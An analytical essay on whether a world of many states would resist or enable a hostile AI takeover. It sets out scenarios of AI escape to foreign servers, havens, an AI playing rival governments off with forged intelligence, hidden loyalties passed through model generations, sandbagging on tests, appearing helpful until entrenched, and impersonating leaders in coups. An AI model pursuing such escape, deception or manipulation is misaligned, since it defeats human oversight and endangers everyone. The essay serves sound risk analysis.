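# Whether political fragmentation strengthens or weakens humanity against a hostile AI

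## The question and the terms it needs

Political fragmentation is the division of the world into many states that decide for themselves and answer to no common authority. There are about two hundred such states, and most have their own army. People who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence disagree about whether this would help or hurt humanity if an AI system tried to seize power. Some think division would give the system a place to hide, while others think it would stop the system from taking power everywhere at once.

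A hypothetical case shows where they differ. Suppose an AI system copies itself out of its developer's data centre and onto rented machines in several countries. The developer's government finds out and orders every data centre on its territory to delete the copies. Most other governments do the same, but one doesn't. Perhaps its ministers think the warnings are a rival's trick, or the AI's human helpers pay well, or nobody in the country can tell which servers hold the copies. The AI keeps running there, earns money and buys more machines. Another government has an army whose command network isn't connected to the internet and whose officers take no orders from abroad, so the AI can't reach that army, however many other governments it fools.

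No outsider could give either government an order. People could blame this fragmentation for costing humanity its chance to finish the shutdown, since one country refused, or credit it with keeping the AI from winning, since the other country still has its sealed-off army. An authority able to force the shutdown in the first country could also, if the AI gained control of it, tell the second country's army to stand down.

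*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 Cold Takes blog post by Holden Karnofsky, contains an early version of the worry that fragmentation weakens humanity. It warns that hostile AIs would look for a "headquarters" safe from shutdown, might get one through a deal with some government, and might then arm it until other countries hesitated to attack. *Resilience via fragmented power*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends the opposite view in general terms, claiming that no small group can dominate or destroy a world in which power is dispersed. This claim covers power of every kind, with examples from organisms and markets, so applying it to states requires further argument.

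### Hostile AI and takeover

A hostile AI is an AI system, or many copies of one, that acts to gain power against the will of the people meant to control it. "Hostile" describes its conduct and implies no hatred or other feelings. The word "rogue", used in the news, is looser. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) applies it to AI that acts outside human control or pursues goals humans didn't intend, which would include an agent that breaks a rule to finish its assigned job. Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) separates adversarial loss of control, where an AI intentionally undermines its overseers, from accidental loss of control, where people grow too dependent on AI or many systems interact too fast for anyone to step in. Only adversarial cases involve a hostile AI. The definition also excludes a general who seizes power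 with the help of an obedient AI, although *Resilience via fragmented power* treats that danger as much the same because both concentrate power.

The number of copies an AI could run affects how hard it would be to switch off. Cold Takes assumes that training the first human-level system takes about 10^30 arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes about 10^14 operations a second. The computation used for training could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or roughly 300 million copies for a year. These inputs are rough guesses from 2022 about a system arriving around 2036, and they could be far off. But even far fewer copies would make the AI hard to switch off, and Axios points out that strong systems already run across many computers, so shutting down one wouldn't stop them.

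A takeover has happened when a hostile AI controls enough force, infrastructure or institutions that humans can no longer remove it. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, whose definition Gruetzemacher adopts, uses the broader term "loss of control" for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or ...". A takeover covers only the cases where it is impossible. If an AI blacks out a country for a month before engineers delete it, that is a disaster but not a takeover. A takeover also doesn't have to kill everyone. Gruetzemacher expects that irreversible outcomes would vary in severity and wouldn't always mean extinction.

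It also matters whose control is at stake. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and says it is always relative to who holds it and at what level. If an AI overruns one country, the people there have lost control but their neighbours have not. "Takeover" without qualification refers to humanity as a whole, and much of the dispute is about whether other countries could contain an AI that had overrun one country, or whether it would use that country as a base to defeat them.

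Chin and colleagues also summarise a scheme by Bales (2024) that distinguishes domination, where AI systems exercise power over people, from incapacitation, where they undermine people's power to get what they want, and disenfranchisement, where they play the key role in deciding humanity's future. Incapacitation doesn't require an AI to be in charge, since enough disruption would cause it. A divided world might be hard to dominate but still easy to incapacitate, so I would be wary of any argument that assumes protection against one is protection against the other without explaining why.

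### Havens, capture and decision centres

A haven is a territory where a hostile AI can keep running because the state there is unable or unwilling to stop it. The haven argument is the claim that fragmentation weakens humanity because one haven is enough for a hostile AI to survive and grow.

"Unable" includes states that don't know what is happening on their territory, though people usually picture a state that is unwilling to act. Most of the ways Cold Takes describes for AIs to get a headquarters involve private property. Human allies rent servers in their own names, or AIs working inside a company use its machines for their own ends and fake the evidence of what they are doing. Either could happen in a country with a capable government, such as the United States, and a single world government would still have warehouses its police had never inspected.

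An online essay, *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, describes a scenario exercise in Washington in which the players shut the AI down internationally and unplugged all the servers. They still lost, because the lockdown took a few months and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. Since this was a game, the ending reflects what the players found believable. But no state in that account refused to act. The players lost through slowness and ignorance, which depend only partly on how many governments there are.

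Capture means gaining control of a government, army or agency, from inside or outside, while its formal structure stays in place. For example, a president may still sign the orders while someone else decides what is in them. A haven doesn't require capture, because a poor government with no cyber police may host one without being bribed or deceived. A captured government may shelter no servers and only veto joint action abroad.

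Political division could make capture harder, because an attacker has more governments to win over, or easier, because the attacker can set them against one another. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *Do not conquer what you cannot defend* expects less coordinated groups to be easier to co-opt, and cites the long record of divide-and-conquer tactics. The comment is informal, but I take it seriously because it goes against the assumption that many separate targets must be safer than one.

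A decision centre is a body that can decide and act on its own, such as a government, a military command or a grid operator. The number of states is a poor measure of the number of decision centres, because a government that waits for a patron state's instructions adds little to the total, while a large federation may contain dozens of bodies able to act alone.

### Legal, political and technical fragmentation

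Legal fragmentation means there are many jurisdictions, so a warrant or shutdown order binds people in one territory but not in the next. Political fragmentation, in the sense that matters for defence, means rival governments have their own armies and no government commands the others. Technical fragmentation means networks and machines are separate, so breaking into one gives no access to another.

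These can occur separately. The United States has one army and one foreign policy, yet its state legislatures passed a record number of AI-related bills while federal policy moved toward deregulation, according to Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index. The European Union has one AI law, but its 27 members keep their own armed forces. A defence ministry that keeps its command network off the internet has technical separation inside a single government. Rival countries may have very little technical separation. Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, relied on a Chinese model for its forensic analysis after OpenAI's agents broke into the platform, according to Gallagher, Manson and Robertson's *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*.

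The two sides of the dispute mean different things by fragmentation. The haven argument depends on legal and political fragmentation, because it assumes that no court can reach the servers and no outsider can make the local government act. Separate machines hinder a hostile AI. The case for division depends on armies that don't answer to one another and machines that don't share the same flaws, and it gains little from differences in law. So a world of two hundred legal systems running on a few companies' software would have the weakness that worries one side without much of the protection that the other side counts on.

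### Compared with what

"Strengthens" and "weakens" need a measure and a point of comparison. The measure here is the chance of a takeover rather than the amount of damage along the way, since a divided world might suffer more local disasters and still be less likely to be taken over. The question is also about defence once a hostile AI exists. Rivalry between states may push developers to hurry and so make such an AI more likely, which would count against fragmentation even if division helped defence.

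One proposed alternative to the present arrangement is a global authority, an international body with power to control advanced AI in every state. No government could lawfully refuse its shutdown order, but if the authority were captured, every state would be affected.

Another is close cooperation, in which states stay sovereign but act together when it matters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario of this kind, which it presents as plausible but not as a forecast. In it, a rogue AI takes down critical infrastructure and causes hundreds of deaths. Governments shut down and delete every copy, then agree on measures such as limits on the size of new training runs, and on ways to verify compliance. This is a demanding comparison because it assumes cooperation that critics of fragmentation say a divided world can't achieve.

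A powerful state can also use coercion, hacking or bombing a haven without permission at the risk of war. Gruetzemacher holds that once the AI was well entrenched, no single nation could manage a major incident without either cooperating with other nations or violating their sovereignty. Fragmentation therefore makes it risky, but not impossible, to reach a haven.

The remaining comparison is with a world of fewer, larger blocs, such as one around the United States and one around China. Fewer governments would have to agree, but the AI would gain more from each capture. It's quite possible that fragmentation protects humanity better than a captured global authority would but worse than close cooperation would. If so, a simple "yes" or "no" to the main question would be misleading.

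### Where frontier AI is built

In building frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems at a given time, the world already looks more like two unequal blocs than two hundred states. Companies produced over 90% of notable AI models in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), and the United States accounted for 59 of that year's notable models and China for 35. "Notable" is a wider category than "frontier", so the count is weak evidence of who leads.

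AI hardware is more unevenly distributed. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022 about 72% of AI compute, the processing capacity of specialised chips, has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The Chinese figure is uncertain because smuggling is hard to measure. Epoch's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's total through 2025. By Epoch's count, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

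Those shares leave about 18% of the compute for all other countries. An escaped AI would therefore most likely start in the United States or China, and a haven in a small state would begin with little hardware of its own. This weakens the simplest form of the haven argument but doesn't refute it, because an AI with money could rent machines elsewhere from inside its haven. More governments now pursue what Stanford HAI calls sovereign AI strategies. If they succeed, compute would be spread across more countries, and more states would have hardware that an AI hiding there could use.

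According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic all acknowledged in 2026 that their models had entered outside computer systems without authorisation. These were not hostile AIs in the sense used here, because OpenAI's agents were using unapproved means to complete tasks people had set them, and nothing public suggests that the other companies' models were seeking power. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, judged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that agents inside those four companies could plausibly start small unauthorised operations but could not make them highly robust. It expected the robustness of such operations to grow substantially within months.

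Nobody has reported an AI system attempting a takeover. This is only partly reassuring, because Anthropic discovered its own models' break-ins, some of them months old, only when it audited its tests after OpenAI's disclosure. Military experience doesn't provide direct evidence either, because traditional defence planning deals with human opponents, as *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) observes. The evidence on fragmentation is therefore indirect, and comes from economic models of shared defence, divided societies that faced stronger invaders, COVID-19 and power grids under attack. All of these differ from a hostile AI in ways that could change the answer. For example, a virus can't change its strategy in response to government announcements, and an invading army couldn't copy itself.

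## The case that division helps a hostile AI

People who think fragmentation weakens humanity usually start from an asymmetry. Humans have to shut down every copy of a hostile AI, while the AI needs only one place where they fail. In full, the haven argument goes roughly like this:

1. A hostile AI gets copies of itself onto machines that its developer doesn't control.
2. Most states try to shut the copies down, but at least one can't or won't.
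3. In that haven the AI earns money, gathers computing power and grows faster than other states can cut it off.
4. Because the haven is a sovereign state, nobody else steps in by force until it is too late.
5. The AI grows strong enough to take over everywhere else.

It resembles Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, the idea that some future invention could devastate civilisation unless someone is able to police everybody.

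### From escape to haven

The first step requires an AI that can defeat its own developer's security. Carl Shulman, a researcher interviewed on the Dwarkesh Podcast, stresses hacking for this reason. He says that by the time an AI is piloting armed robots or controlling territory, it has already done a lot that it wasn't supposed to do, so it would have had to get past human checks much earlier.

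Part of this step has already happened inside a company. Platformer, citing OpenAI's own report, says that OpenAI's agents used a series of exploits in July 2026 to gain full administrator access to an internal research cluster. That is still some way from a copy that runs elsewhere for months without anyone noticing. METR published a "rogue replication" threat model in November 2024, and *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, RAND, 2025) cites it among the scenarios in which an AI spreads over the internet to computers around the world and coordinates its copies online.

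A single copy of the AI might need little hardware. Suppose the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, take up five terabytes. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of chip memory, so one copy would fill about eight servers. They would draw 80 kilowatts at ten kilowatts each, which an ordinary office building could probably supply. Some firms that rent out servers have asked customers for little or no proof of identity.

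The second step requires at least one state to fail or refuse. There are about two hundred states, so if they decide independently, at least one is likely to refuse even if the chance for each is small. A crackdown in some countries could also create a haven elsewhere. If the United States and its allies began confiscating chips, a country with looser rules might attract the customers and engineers who left, and its government would then have a commercial reason to doubt the warnings.

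For the later steps, the haven has to give the AI time. Karnofsky explains on Cold Takes why other governments might hesitate even before the AI had weapons to deter them. They could see that AIs at a headquarters were seeking autonomy, collecting resources and doing some unethical things, and still be unsure how large the threat was. The AIs might also split up among several headquarters. Governments tend to disagree about ambiguous threats, and in a politically fragmented world nobody can settle the disagreement.

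### Whether numbers would be enough

Karnofsky (2022) makes the best-known argument that an AI with a safe base could go on to win. He imagines several hundred million copies of an AI, each about as capable as a skilled remote worker rather than far cleverer than people. That would be over a thousand times the workforce of Intel or Google, over a hundred times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could add to their numbers by spending their earnings on more hardware and by researching how to run more copies on the same hardware. Karnofsky thinks they might end up with a "virtual economy" at least as large as the human one.

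He also answers the objection that spreading AI among many companies and governments would create a balance of power. He says the balance doesn't help if the AIs have goals that differ from humans' and are willing to coordinate with each other, because what matters then is the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans.

This answer supports the haven argument less than it seems to. If nearly all AIs joined the revolt, a single world government that relied on the same AIs would lose too, so the number of states would hardly matter. A haven matters most when only some AIs are hostile, and the number of hostile copies is then much smaller. On Karnofsky's own inputs, a haven with a thousandth of the computing power that trained the system could run about 300,000 copies. That is still a formidable workforce, but the developer, using its training hardware, could run a thousand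 copies for every one in the haven.

Karnofsky has since put more weight on the difficulties AIs would face. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025, he guessed that many of these would come from coordinating with each other, for instance between AIs at different companies. He still expected humanity to be in serious trouble if almost all of them were trying to take over, even for different reasons. He also suggested that an AI's best early strategy might be to do nothing wrong. It would be helpful and honest, people would put it in charge of more and more, and it would already have won by the time it acted.

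An AI that followed this strategy would gain its power in the richest states with their governments' approval, so closing every haven wouldn't help stop it. The haven argument applies to an AI that has already revealed its hostility or escaped while still weak.

*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also tentatively criticizes the 2022 scenario because it seems to leave out the likely geopolitical context. People who worry about fragmentation would say that adding this context makes things worse, because the AI could use governments' fear of one another.

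### Setting governments against each other

Suppose a hostile AI makes the same secret offer to two rival governments. Each can shelter some of the AI's servers in return for the design of a much better missile defence. The table gives made-up scores for how one government ranks the outcomes, with higher numbers better.

| | Rival refuses | Rival accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Refuse the offer** | 3 | 1 |
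| **Accept the offer** | 4 | 2 |

Accepting scores higher whatever the rival does. If both governments reason this way, both accept, and each gets 2 instead of the 3 it would have had if both had refused. The AI gets two havens, and neither government gains an advantage over the other. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a standard model in game theory.

The result depends on the payoff of 4, which means that a government would rather be the only one to deal with the AI than have nobody deal with it. Ministers who understood that the AI meant to take over wouldn't rank things that way. If the 4 is lowered to 2.5, refusing becomes the better choice when the rival also refuses. But the government must now guess what the rival will do. If p is the probability that the rival refuses, refusing is worth 3p + (1 − p) on average and accepting is worth 2.5p + 2(1 − p), so refusing is better only when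 p is above two thirds. Two governments that both understand the danger could therefore still accept because they distrust each other.

An AI could directly increase that distrust. If it had broken into both defence ministries, it might give one government genuine secrets about the other, along with one forged document suggesting that the rival had already made a deal. The government could verify the genuine secrets, which would make the forgery easier to believe.

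Shulman proposes using what effective human politicians achieve as a lower bound on an AI's leverage. Human invaders have benefited from local rivalries, as Hernán Cortés did when Tlaxcala joined him against the Aztecs. But the comparison may slightly overstate the AI's leverage. A human ally can offer a shared future or a marriage between ruling families, whereas a government could cut the power to the AI's servers as soon as it had received its missile design. The AI would have to deliver its help in stages or hold back something the government still wanted.

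A world under one government would have factions too, and an AI could make offers to its generals or provincial governors. But fragmentation probably makes this weakness worse, because rival states already have separate armies, secrets, and long-standing reasons to fear each other.

### Competition and uneven rules

Rivalry might also make states careless about the AI systems they already use. Suppose a hostile AI is loose and a government suspects that it has tampered with the AI running its air defences. The safe course is to switch the system off and inspect it, which might take weeks. If a hostile neighbour keeps its own system running, the country would be exposed to attack during that time, and the government may decide to keep using the suspect system. A common authority over both countries would remove the fear of being attacked by the neighbour during the inspection.

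In his 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky argues that too many of those competing to develop AI don't want to slow down, because they don't believe in the risks or are willing to run them. He rejects the usual account, in which everyone would like to go slower but nobody dares to do so alone. He estimates that if everyone who shares his worries stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow only slightly. He works at Anthropic, which his wife co-founded, and his view supports the company's staying in the race, so readers may want to discount it somewhat. If he is right, fewer governments would want to join a treaty promising mutual restraint than the usual account implies, and a power to compel them would matter more. He does say that high assurance of safety would require an end to racing and the same rules for everyone.

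Several of the companies in the AI race are American and already answer to one federal government, so putting countries under a common authority wouldn't end the competition unless that authority also used its power over companies.

One small case shows how unevenly states can respond to the same AI system. In December 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began producing thousands of sexualised images an hour of people who hadn't consented, including minors. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* reports that Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok outright. Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation, French authorities raided the Paris offices of X, the social network, and Brazil's chief prosecutor gave X five days to stop the images. California's attorney general sent a cease-and-desist letter. xAI responded by blocking such images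 only where they were illegal, so users elsewhere could still make them.

Just Security argues that the most permissive rules set the minimum standard, and that nobody could have stopped the images without effective multilateral coordination. The second claim seems too strong. xAI is an American company, so the United States could have done a great deal alone if its law and politics had allowed it. The case does show that governments that object to the same harm act at different speeds and with different strictness, and that an operator can adjust to each separately.

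The Grok case is weaker evidence about a hostile AI. Grok had an owner with offices to raid and a reason to obey the law, and the stakes were far lower than in a takeover, so we can infer little from it about whether any state would knowingly shelter a dangerous AI. A hostile AI would also be harder to handle in one respect. Indonesia's ban could at least cut off users in Indonesia, but deleting a hostile AI from Indonesian servers wouldn't stop it from attacking the country from elsewhere.

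### Last resorts that need many states

If a hostile AI had already spread around the world, governments might consider drastic measures against all its copies at once. Vermeer examined three such measures, chosen because they could have global reach and the United States might be able to carry them out alone at short notice. He concluded that none was likely to be reliable. Other states are a large part of the difficulty with two of them.

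One way to fight a hostile AI is to explode nuclear warheads high above the Earth, which creates an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. At its peak the pulse could put about 500 volts into a wire one centimetre long. But a single explosion produces a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take around 150 of them, with pauses for the atmosphere to recover. Buildings also weaken the pulse, and a windowless building with metal siding cuts it to about a tenth. Copies of the AI in a data centre might survive while people lost the power grid they needed to fight back. If a country did this without warning other nuclear powers, they would see what looked exactly like a first strike and might retaliate. A single authority in charge of every warhead would not face that risk, though it would still face the physical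 problems.

Another option is to shut down the internet, so that the copies can't spread or coordinate. Vermeer looked at three ways to do it:

- **Routing.** Networks constantly announce to each other which addresses they can reach. If the largest backbone companies all withdrew their announcements at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But most of those companies are probably outside the United States, and Washington would need control of nearly all of them.
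- **The name system.** Computers look up the numerical address behind a website's name in a directory, and twelve organisations operate the servers at its root. Nine have their headquarters in the United States and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so a few friendly governments could probably agree to act. Stored copies of the directory would keep most lookups working for about a day, however, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
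- **Physical connections.** There are over a thousand exchange points where networks meet, and more than six hundred submarine cables in use or planned. Disabling the 10–20 largest exchange points and key groups of cables would probably disrupt a significant majority of traffic. Cutting everything would be impossible in any useful time, because satellites, private cables and connections within countries would remain.

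Vermeer argues more generally that engineers built the internet to be redundant and distributed, with few central points where anyone could switch it off, so a shutdown might need many governments and companies to agree in time. This supports the haven argument only in part, because a world government would face some of the same obstacles. It could order every exchange point to disconnect, but it would still need thousands of workers at hundreds of sites to carry out the order. The AI could also do without the domain name system whether or not states merged, and none of the three methods would delete any copies of it.

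The remaining option is to release specialised AI programs, some to use up the computing power that the hostile AI needs and others to hunt down its copies. Vermeer considers this more promising than the other options but highly speculative, since a program strong enough to win might also escape control. He advises planning with other countries before a crisis, so that each can respond quickly on its own territory. That would narrow the gap that the haven argument relies on without requiring a common government.

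### Starving or striking a haven

One objection to the haven argument is that a haven might have too few chips and too little electricity to matter. Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States and China, and other states could stop selling chips to a small haven, cut its cables or bomb its data centres. Vermeer himself thinks that where authorities can identify specific targets, measures such as cutting the power to a group of data centres would probably be better than a nuclear pulse.

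Suppose a hostile AI starts with a thousandth of the computing power that everyone else has. To catch up, it needs to double its computing power relative to everyone else's about ten times. If it doubles its hardware every three months while everyone else's doubles every year, it gains three doublings a year and needs more than three years. If it doubles every month, it needs about eleven months. The hardware behind that growth would be hard to hide, because more copies of the AI mean more machines, more payments and more people who have dealt with its agents.

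Defenders of the argument reply that the AI could rent its machines elsewhere and use the haven only for bank accounts, front companies and human staff. If it split into dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each with its own security, finding one wouldn't lead investigators to the rest. This is a fair reply, but the AI would then have to hide its machines from the police in stricter countries, so its survival would no longer depend only on one government's refusal to act.

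Defenders of this argument would respond to the threat of bombing by pointing to havens that are too dangerous to attack, such as nuclear-armed states and their close allies. These would protect the AI much better, but they reduce the number of useful havens from about two hundred to a few dozen at most, and the weakest states are rarely the best protected.

People who think division helps a hostile AI can also argue that the AI doesn't need to match everyone else's computing power. A few thousand copies designing a pathogen might do enormous harm. But even if the pathogen killed or incapacitated huge numbers of people, the AI would still have to gain control over the survivors.

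The unproven premise is that an AI could grow in a haven faster than other states could cut it off. It is much easier to believe that an AI could survive there, since insurgents and criminal hackers often last for years against governments that badly want to get rid of them. Some insurgents, such as the Taliban, have gone on to rule the country they fought in, but none has used it as a base to take over the rest of the world.

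## The case that division protects humanity

People who think division protects humanity usually object to the last step of the haven argument, where an AI with a safe base in one country goes on to defeat all the others. The AI would have to beat or capture many governments, each with its own army, police and central bank, and no official in one of them can order the rest to surrender. This no-single-point-of-capture argument holds that a divided world contains no office, network or person whose capture would give an attacker control of every country.

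If a hostile AI took control of the government of a country with fifty million people, it would get that country's soldiers, tax records and power stations. It could also print the country's money, but foreign banks wouldn't have to accept it. Russia couldn't stop Western governments from freezing about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves soon after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. To expand, the AI would have to start again in another country, where different people run the institutions.

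Some of these differences would slow an AI down more than others. Different languages would probably add very little, since current AI models already translate well. Different laws matter more, because they determine whom an attacker has to control. An AI that had learned to blackmail or impersonate a president with sole command of the armed forces would find no such person in Switzerland. A council of seven governs jointly there, and parliament elects a general only for a war or a large mobilisation. Different equipment helps if it actually comes from different makers. Different staff may matter most, because knowing which officers in one defence ministry are in debt doesn't help an AI target another ministry. However, an AI with enough copies could investigate every ministry at once.

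Defenders of division also expect everyone else to learn from each failed attack. When an attack exposes a flaw in widely used software, the maker can fix it for all its customers, so an attacker may get to use a good method only a few times. But nobody can learn from an attack until someone notices it, and some of the break-ins by Anthropic's models went unnoticed for months.

A country that held out could counterattack or help others rebuild. How much this helps depends on the country. New Zealand, for example, might survive a disaster elsewhere but have no way to shut down a data centre in Texas. If the survivors can only hide, the takeover has succeeded, because humans can no longer remove the AI.

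### Arguments from resilience

The Effective Altruism Forum post that makes the general case for dispersed power relies mostly on analogies. An organism survives the death of any one cell, a market kept food in the shops during the COVID-19 lockdowns, and separate civilisations could once oppose a malevolent one or shelter people from it. The post's central claim is nearly true by definition, because power wouldn't be fragmented if a small group could dominate the world.

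Some of the analogies also support the opposite conclusion. An organism can survive the death of any one cell, but one cell that multiplies unchecked can kill it, which is roughly what the haven argument predicts for states. Genghis Khan's empire kept growing for decades under his sons and grandsons, although the author says it did not survive his death. The author recognises that an AI could live forever and copy itself, so the mortality of rulers would offer no protection anyway.

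Allison Duettmann's *Multipolar AI is Underrated* contains more of an argument. Duettmann works at the Foresight Institute, which funds research on decentralised technology. She compares a "unipolar" world, where at the extreme one global authority controls a single superintelligent system, with a "multipolar" one, where many people, institutions and AI systems cooperate under shared rules. She thinks a single organisation would be an irresistible target for attackers. She also thinks it would put less effort into finding faults in its own systems than many organisations would together, so a deceptive AI would be more likely to fool it. The public has often found faults in released models that the developers' testers missed, which gives the second point some support.

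Her historical claim, that unipolar governance has tended to go with totalitarianism and even genocide, is less well supported. She gives no cases, and no government has ever ruled the whole world. Her best technical example is seL4, a small operating-system core that keeps programs apart so that an attacker who breaks into one gains as little as possible. Its developers proved the separation mathematically. But one central component enforces the rules on all the programs, so seL4 is at least as good an analogy for a small, well-checked global authority as for a world without one.

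Duettmann accepts that a multipolar world would bring repeated takeover attempts and give more people access to dangerous biotechnology and cyberweapons. She claims only that it might be the lesser evil and deserves more study. She writes mainly about AI projects, and the number of rival projects need not match the number of states, since one country could contain ten rival AI companies and two hundred states could all depend on a single company. A reader of the essay suggests that if two AIs too strong for humans to defeat were in conflict, humans might still decide the outcome by siding with the better one. Rival states that trained their own models would be more likely to produce such a pair than a single project would, though the same reader points out that having more AIs also makes it more likely that one of them is badly aligned.

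Chin and colleagues argue that civilisation has been resilient because its many peoples and institutions fail for unrelated reasons, so no single shock brings down everything at once. They compare this to diverse ecosystems, where one species can make up for another's decline because the two respond differently to the same conditions. They cite ecological and financial research for the general principle but don't test it on the history of states. They warn that civilisation is losing this protection as a few AI companies come to dominate.

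The principle also fits accidents better than attacks. An attacker can study why one government held out and try something else on the next, whereas a drought doesn't adapt to the crops that survived the last one. Governments that would never fail together by chance might still fail together because the same AI was targeting all of them. For this reason, the political economist Elinor Ostrom's research on overlapping governments can't settle the question either, though it draws on many more real cases.

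### How one government could fall

None of these writers explains in detail how an AI would capture a government. The research organisation Forethought does so in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), although the paper is mainly about people who use AI to seize power. It notes that over 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but that coups are rare in mature democracies because plotters need soldiers to cooperate and soldiers expect one another to stay loyal. Forethought's researchers worry that AI could make the soldiers' cooperation unnecessary.

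A few executives or officials might have exclusive access to AI that was far better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons design and political strategy. It would serve them like an enormous staff of experts who never resigned or spoke to journalists. They might also hide how capable it was, for instance by having it underperform on tests.

Hidden loyalties would work more slowly. The head of an AI company could tell the systems that write its code to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would do the same to its successors, and eventually a defence ministry might buy drones that one of them had designed. The ministry's testers might find nothing, especially if their own AI was much weaker. Researchers have shown that a model can conceal a goal until it has a chance to act on it, but in 2025 Forethought considered such deception basic and easy to discover.

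Replacing soldiers with robots would remove the people who could refuse an illegal order. An army under pressure to deploy robots quickly might train them to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. Someone with much better hacking tools than everyone else could also take over many robots at once if the robots shared the same security flaws.

Coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could stop other units from intervening, according to Forethought. Few officers want to fight their colleagues or end up on the losing side, so each watches what the others seem to be doing. In February 1981 about 200 Civil Guards seized the Spanish parliament and a general sent tanks into Valencia, while some other commanders waited. The attempt collapsed after King Juan Carlos telephoned the commanders and went on television to defend the constitution.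 An AI that controlled the telephones and the broadcasts could have impersonated the king and told the officers to support the coup. In a similar scenario from Forethought, the plotters hack the AI adviser that most officers consult, and it tells them all at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded.

A hostile AI could use the same routes. Forethought mentions that a coup leader might rely on AI systems that pretend to be loyal and later take power from him. From abroad, the first stage would look like an ordinary human coup.

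### What stops at the border

A few battalions can be enough for a coup if they convince others that it has already won, but this bluff works much less well on foreigners. A Spanish captain who believed the coup had won had a reason to go along with it, since he would have to live under the new government, while a Portuguese captain had no such reason and took his orders from Lisbon.

Governments can also build some division into their own forces. Forethought recommends that orders to military AI pass through several officers and that armies use systems from several AI projects, because if a single national project supplied them all, one hidden loyalty or software flaw could affect every system. It accepts that a single project might have advantages, such as better security against an AI that tries to copy itself to outside computers. It also admits that a powerful leader might remove many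 of the safeguards before seizing power.

Other states are harder to remove than checks within a government, because a president can dismiss generals and ignore courts but can't dismiss another country's army. This is probably the best reason to think that separate states provide protection that checks and balances inside a world government wouldn't.

Other countries' independence doesn't guarantee that they will help. Foreign governments have often accepted a successful coup after some protest and resumed trading. A government captured by the AI would also keep its embassies, alliances and access to shared intelligence. If it belonged to NATO, its officers would still work in joint headquarters, where they could learn things that helped the AI infiltrate other members. It could also pay other countries to fight each other, as the Persian Empire did with the Greeks, one of the divide-and-conquer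 cases in the comment on *Do not conquer what you cannot defend*. If nobody noticed the capture, allies might send warnings about the AI to the government it controlled.

The AI would still have to take over one country after another, and how hard that is depends on how much each takeover makes the next one easier.

### Separate commands and their cost

Military planners have long tried to ensure that an enemy can't disable their forces by destroying one headquarters. Governments keep alternative command posts, and six countries put nuclear missiles on submarines, which are very hard to find at sea. Britain has kept at least one of these submarines on patrol since 1969. Each new prime minister handwrites letters telling the submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The letters stay in a safe on board, so a hostile AI that controlled every computer in London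 couldn't edit them.

A hostile AI couldn't command Britain's missile submarines by capturing the government in Washington or Beijing, because no foreign government can give them orders. But Britain takes its missiles from a stock it shares with the United States and relies on an American base to maintain them. A captured American government could let Britain's missiles decay over the years, but France builds its own missiles.

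It is less clear how the submarines would help humanity. Deterrence depends on threatening something the enemy values, and a hostile AI might not value the cities of a country it had captured. It would need its data centres and power stations, and a submarine could destroy those if someone knew where they were, but the strike would kill many people nearby. A submarine couldn't target copies of the AI scattered over thousands of rented machines.

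Submarines also protect a command better against destruction than against capture. While London is intact, the crews act on properly authenticated orders, so an AI that captured the British chain of command might be able to send false orders. A submarine out of contact can't receive false orders, but nobody can warn it about the AI either.

Every extra command is also one more that the AI could take over or that could act by mistake. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, American warships dropped practice depth charges near the Soviet submarine B-59, whose crew had lost contact with Moscow. By some accounts, the captain wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In March 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile that landed in Pakistan. It carried no warhead, and Pakistan didn't retaliate.

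Suppose, for illustration, that each nuclear-armed state has a one in a thousand chance of launching by mistake in any year, and that the mistakes are independent. For one state, the chance of at least one mistaken launch over fifty years is 1 − 0.999^50, or about 5%. For the nine states that now have nuclear weapons, it is 1 − 0.999^450, or about 36%. A hostile AI could raise these odds by faking the signs of an attack. A single world command would have no rival to launch against, so it would avoid most of this risk.

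An accidental nuclear war would not by itself put an AI in control, and an AI that needs electricity and new chips would have its own reasons to avoid such a war. But if the AI could survive the war somewhere safe, the remaining states might be too weak to resist it.

### When a few states hold most of the power

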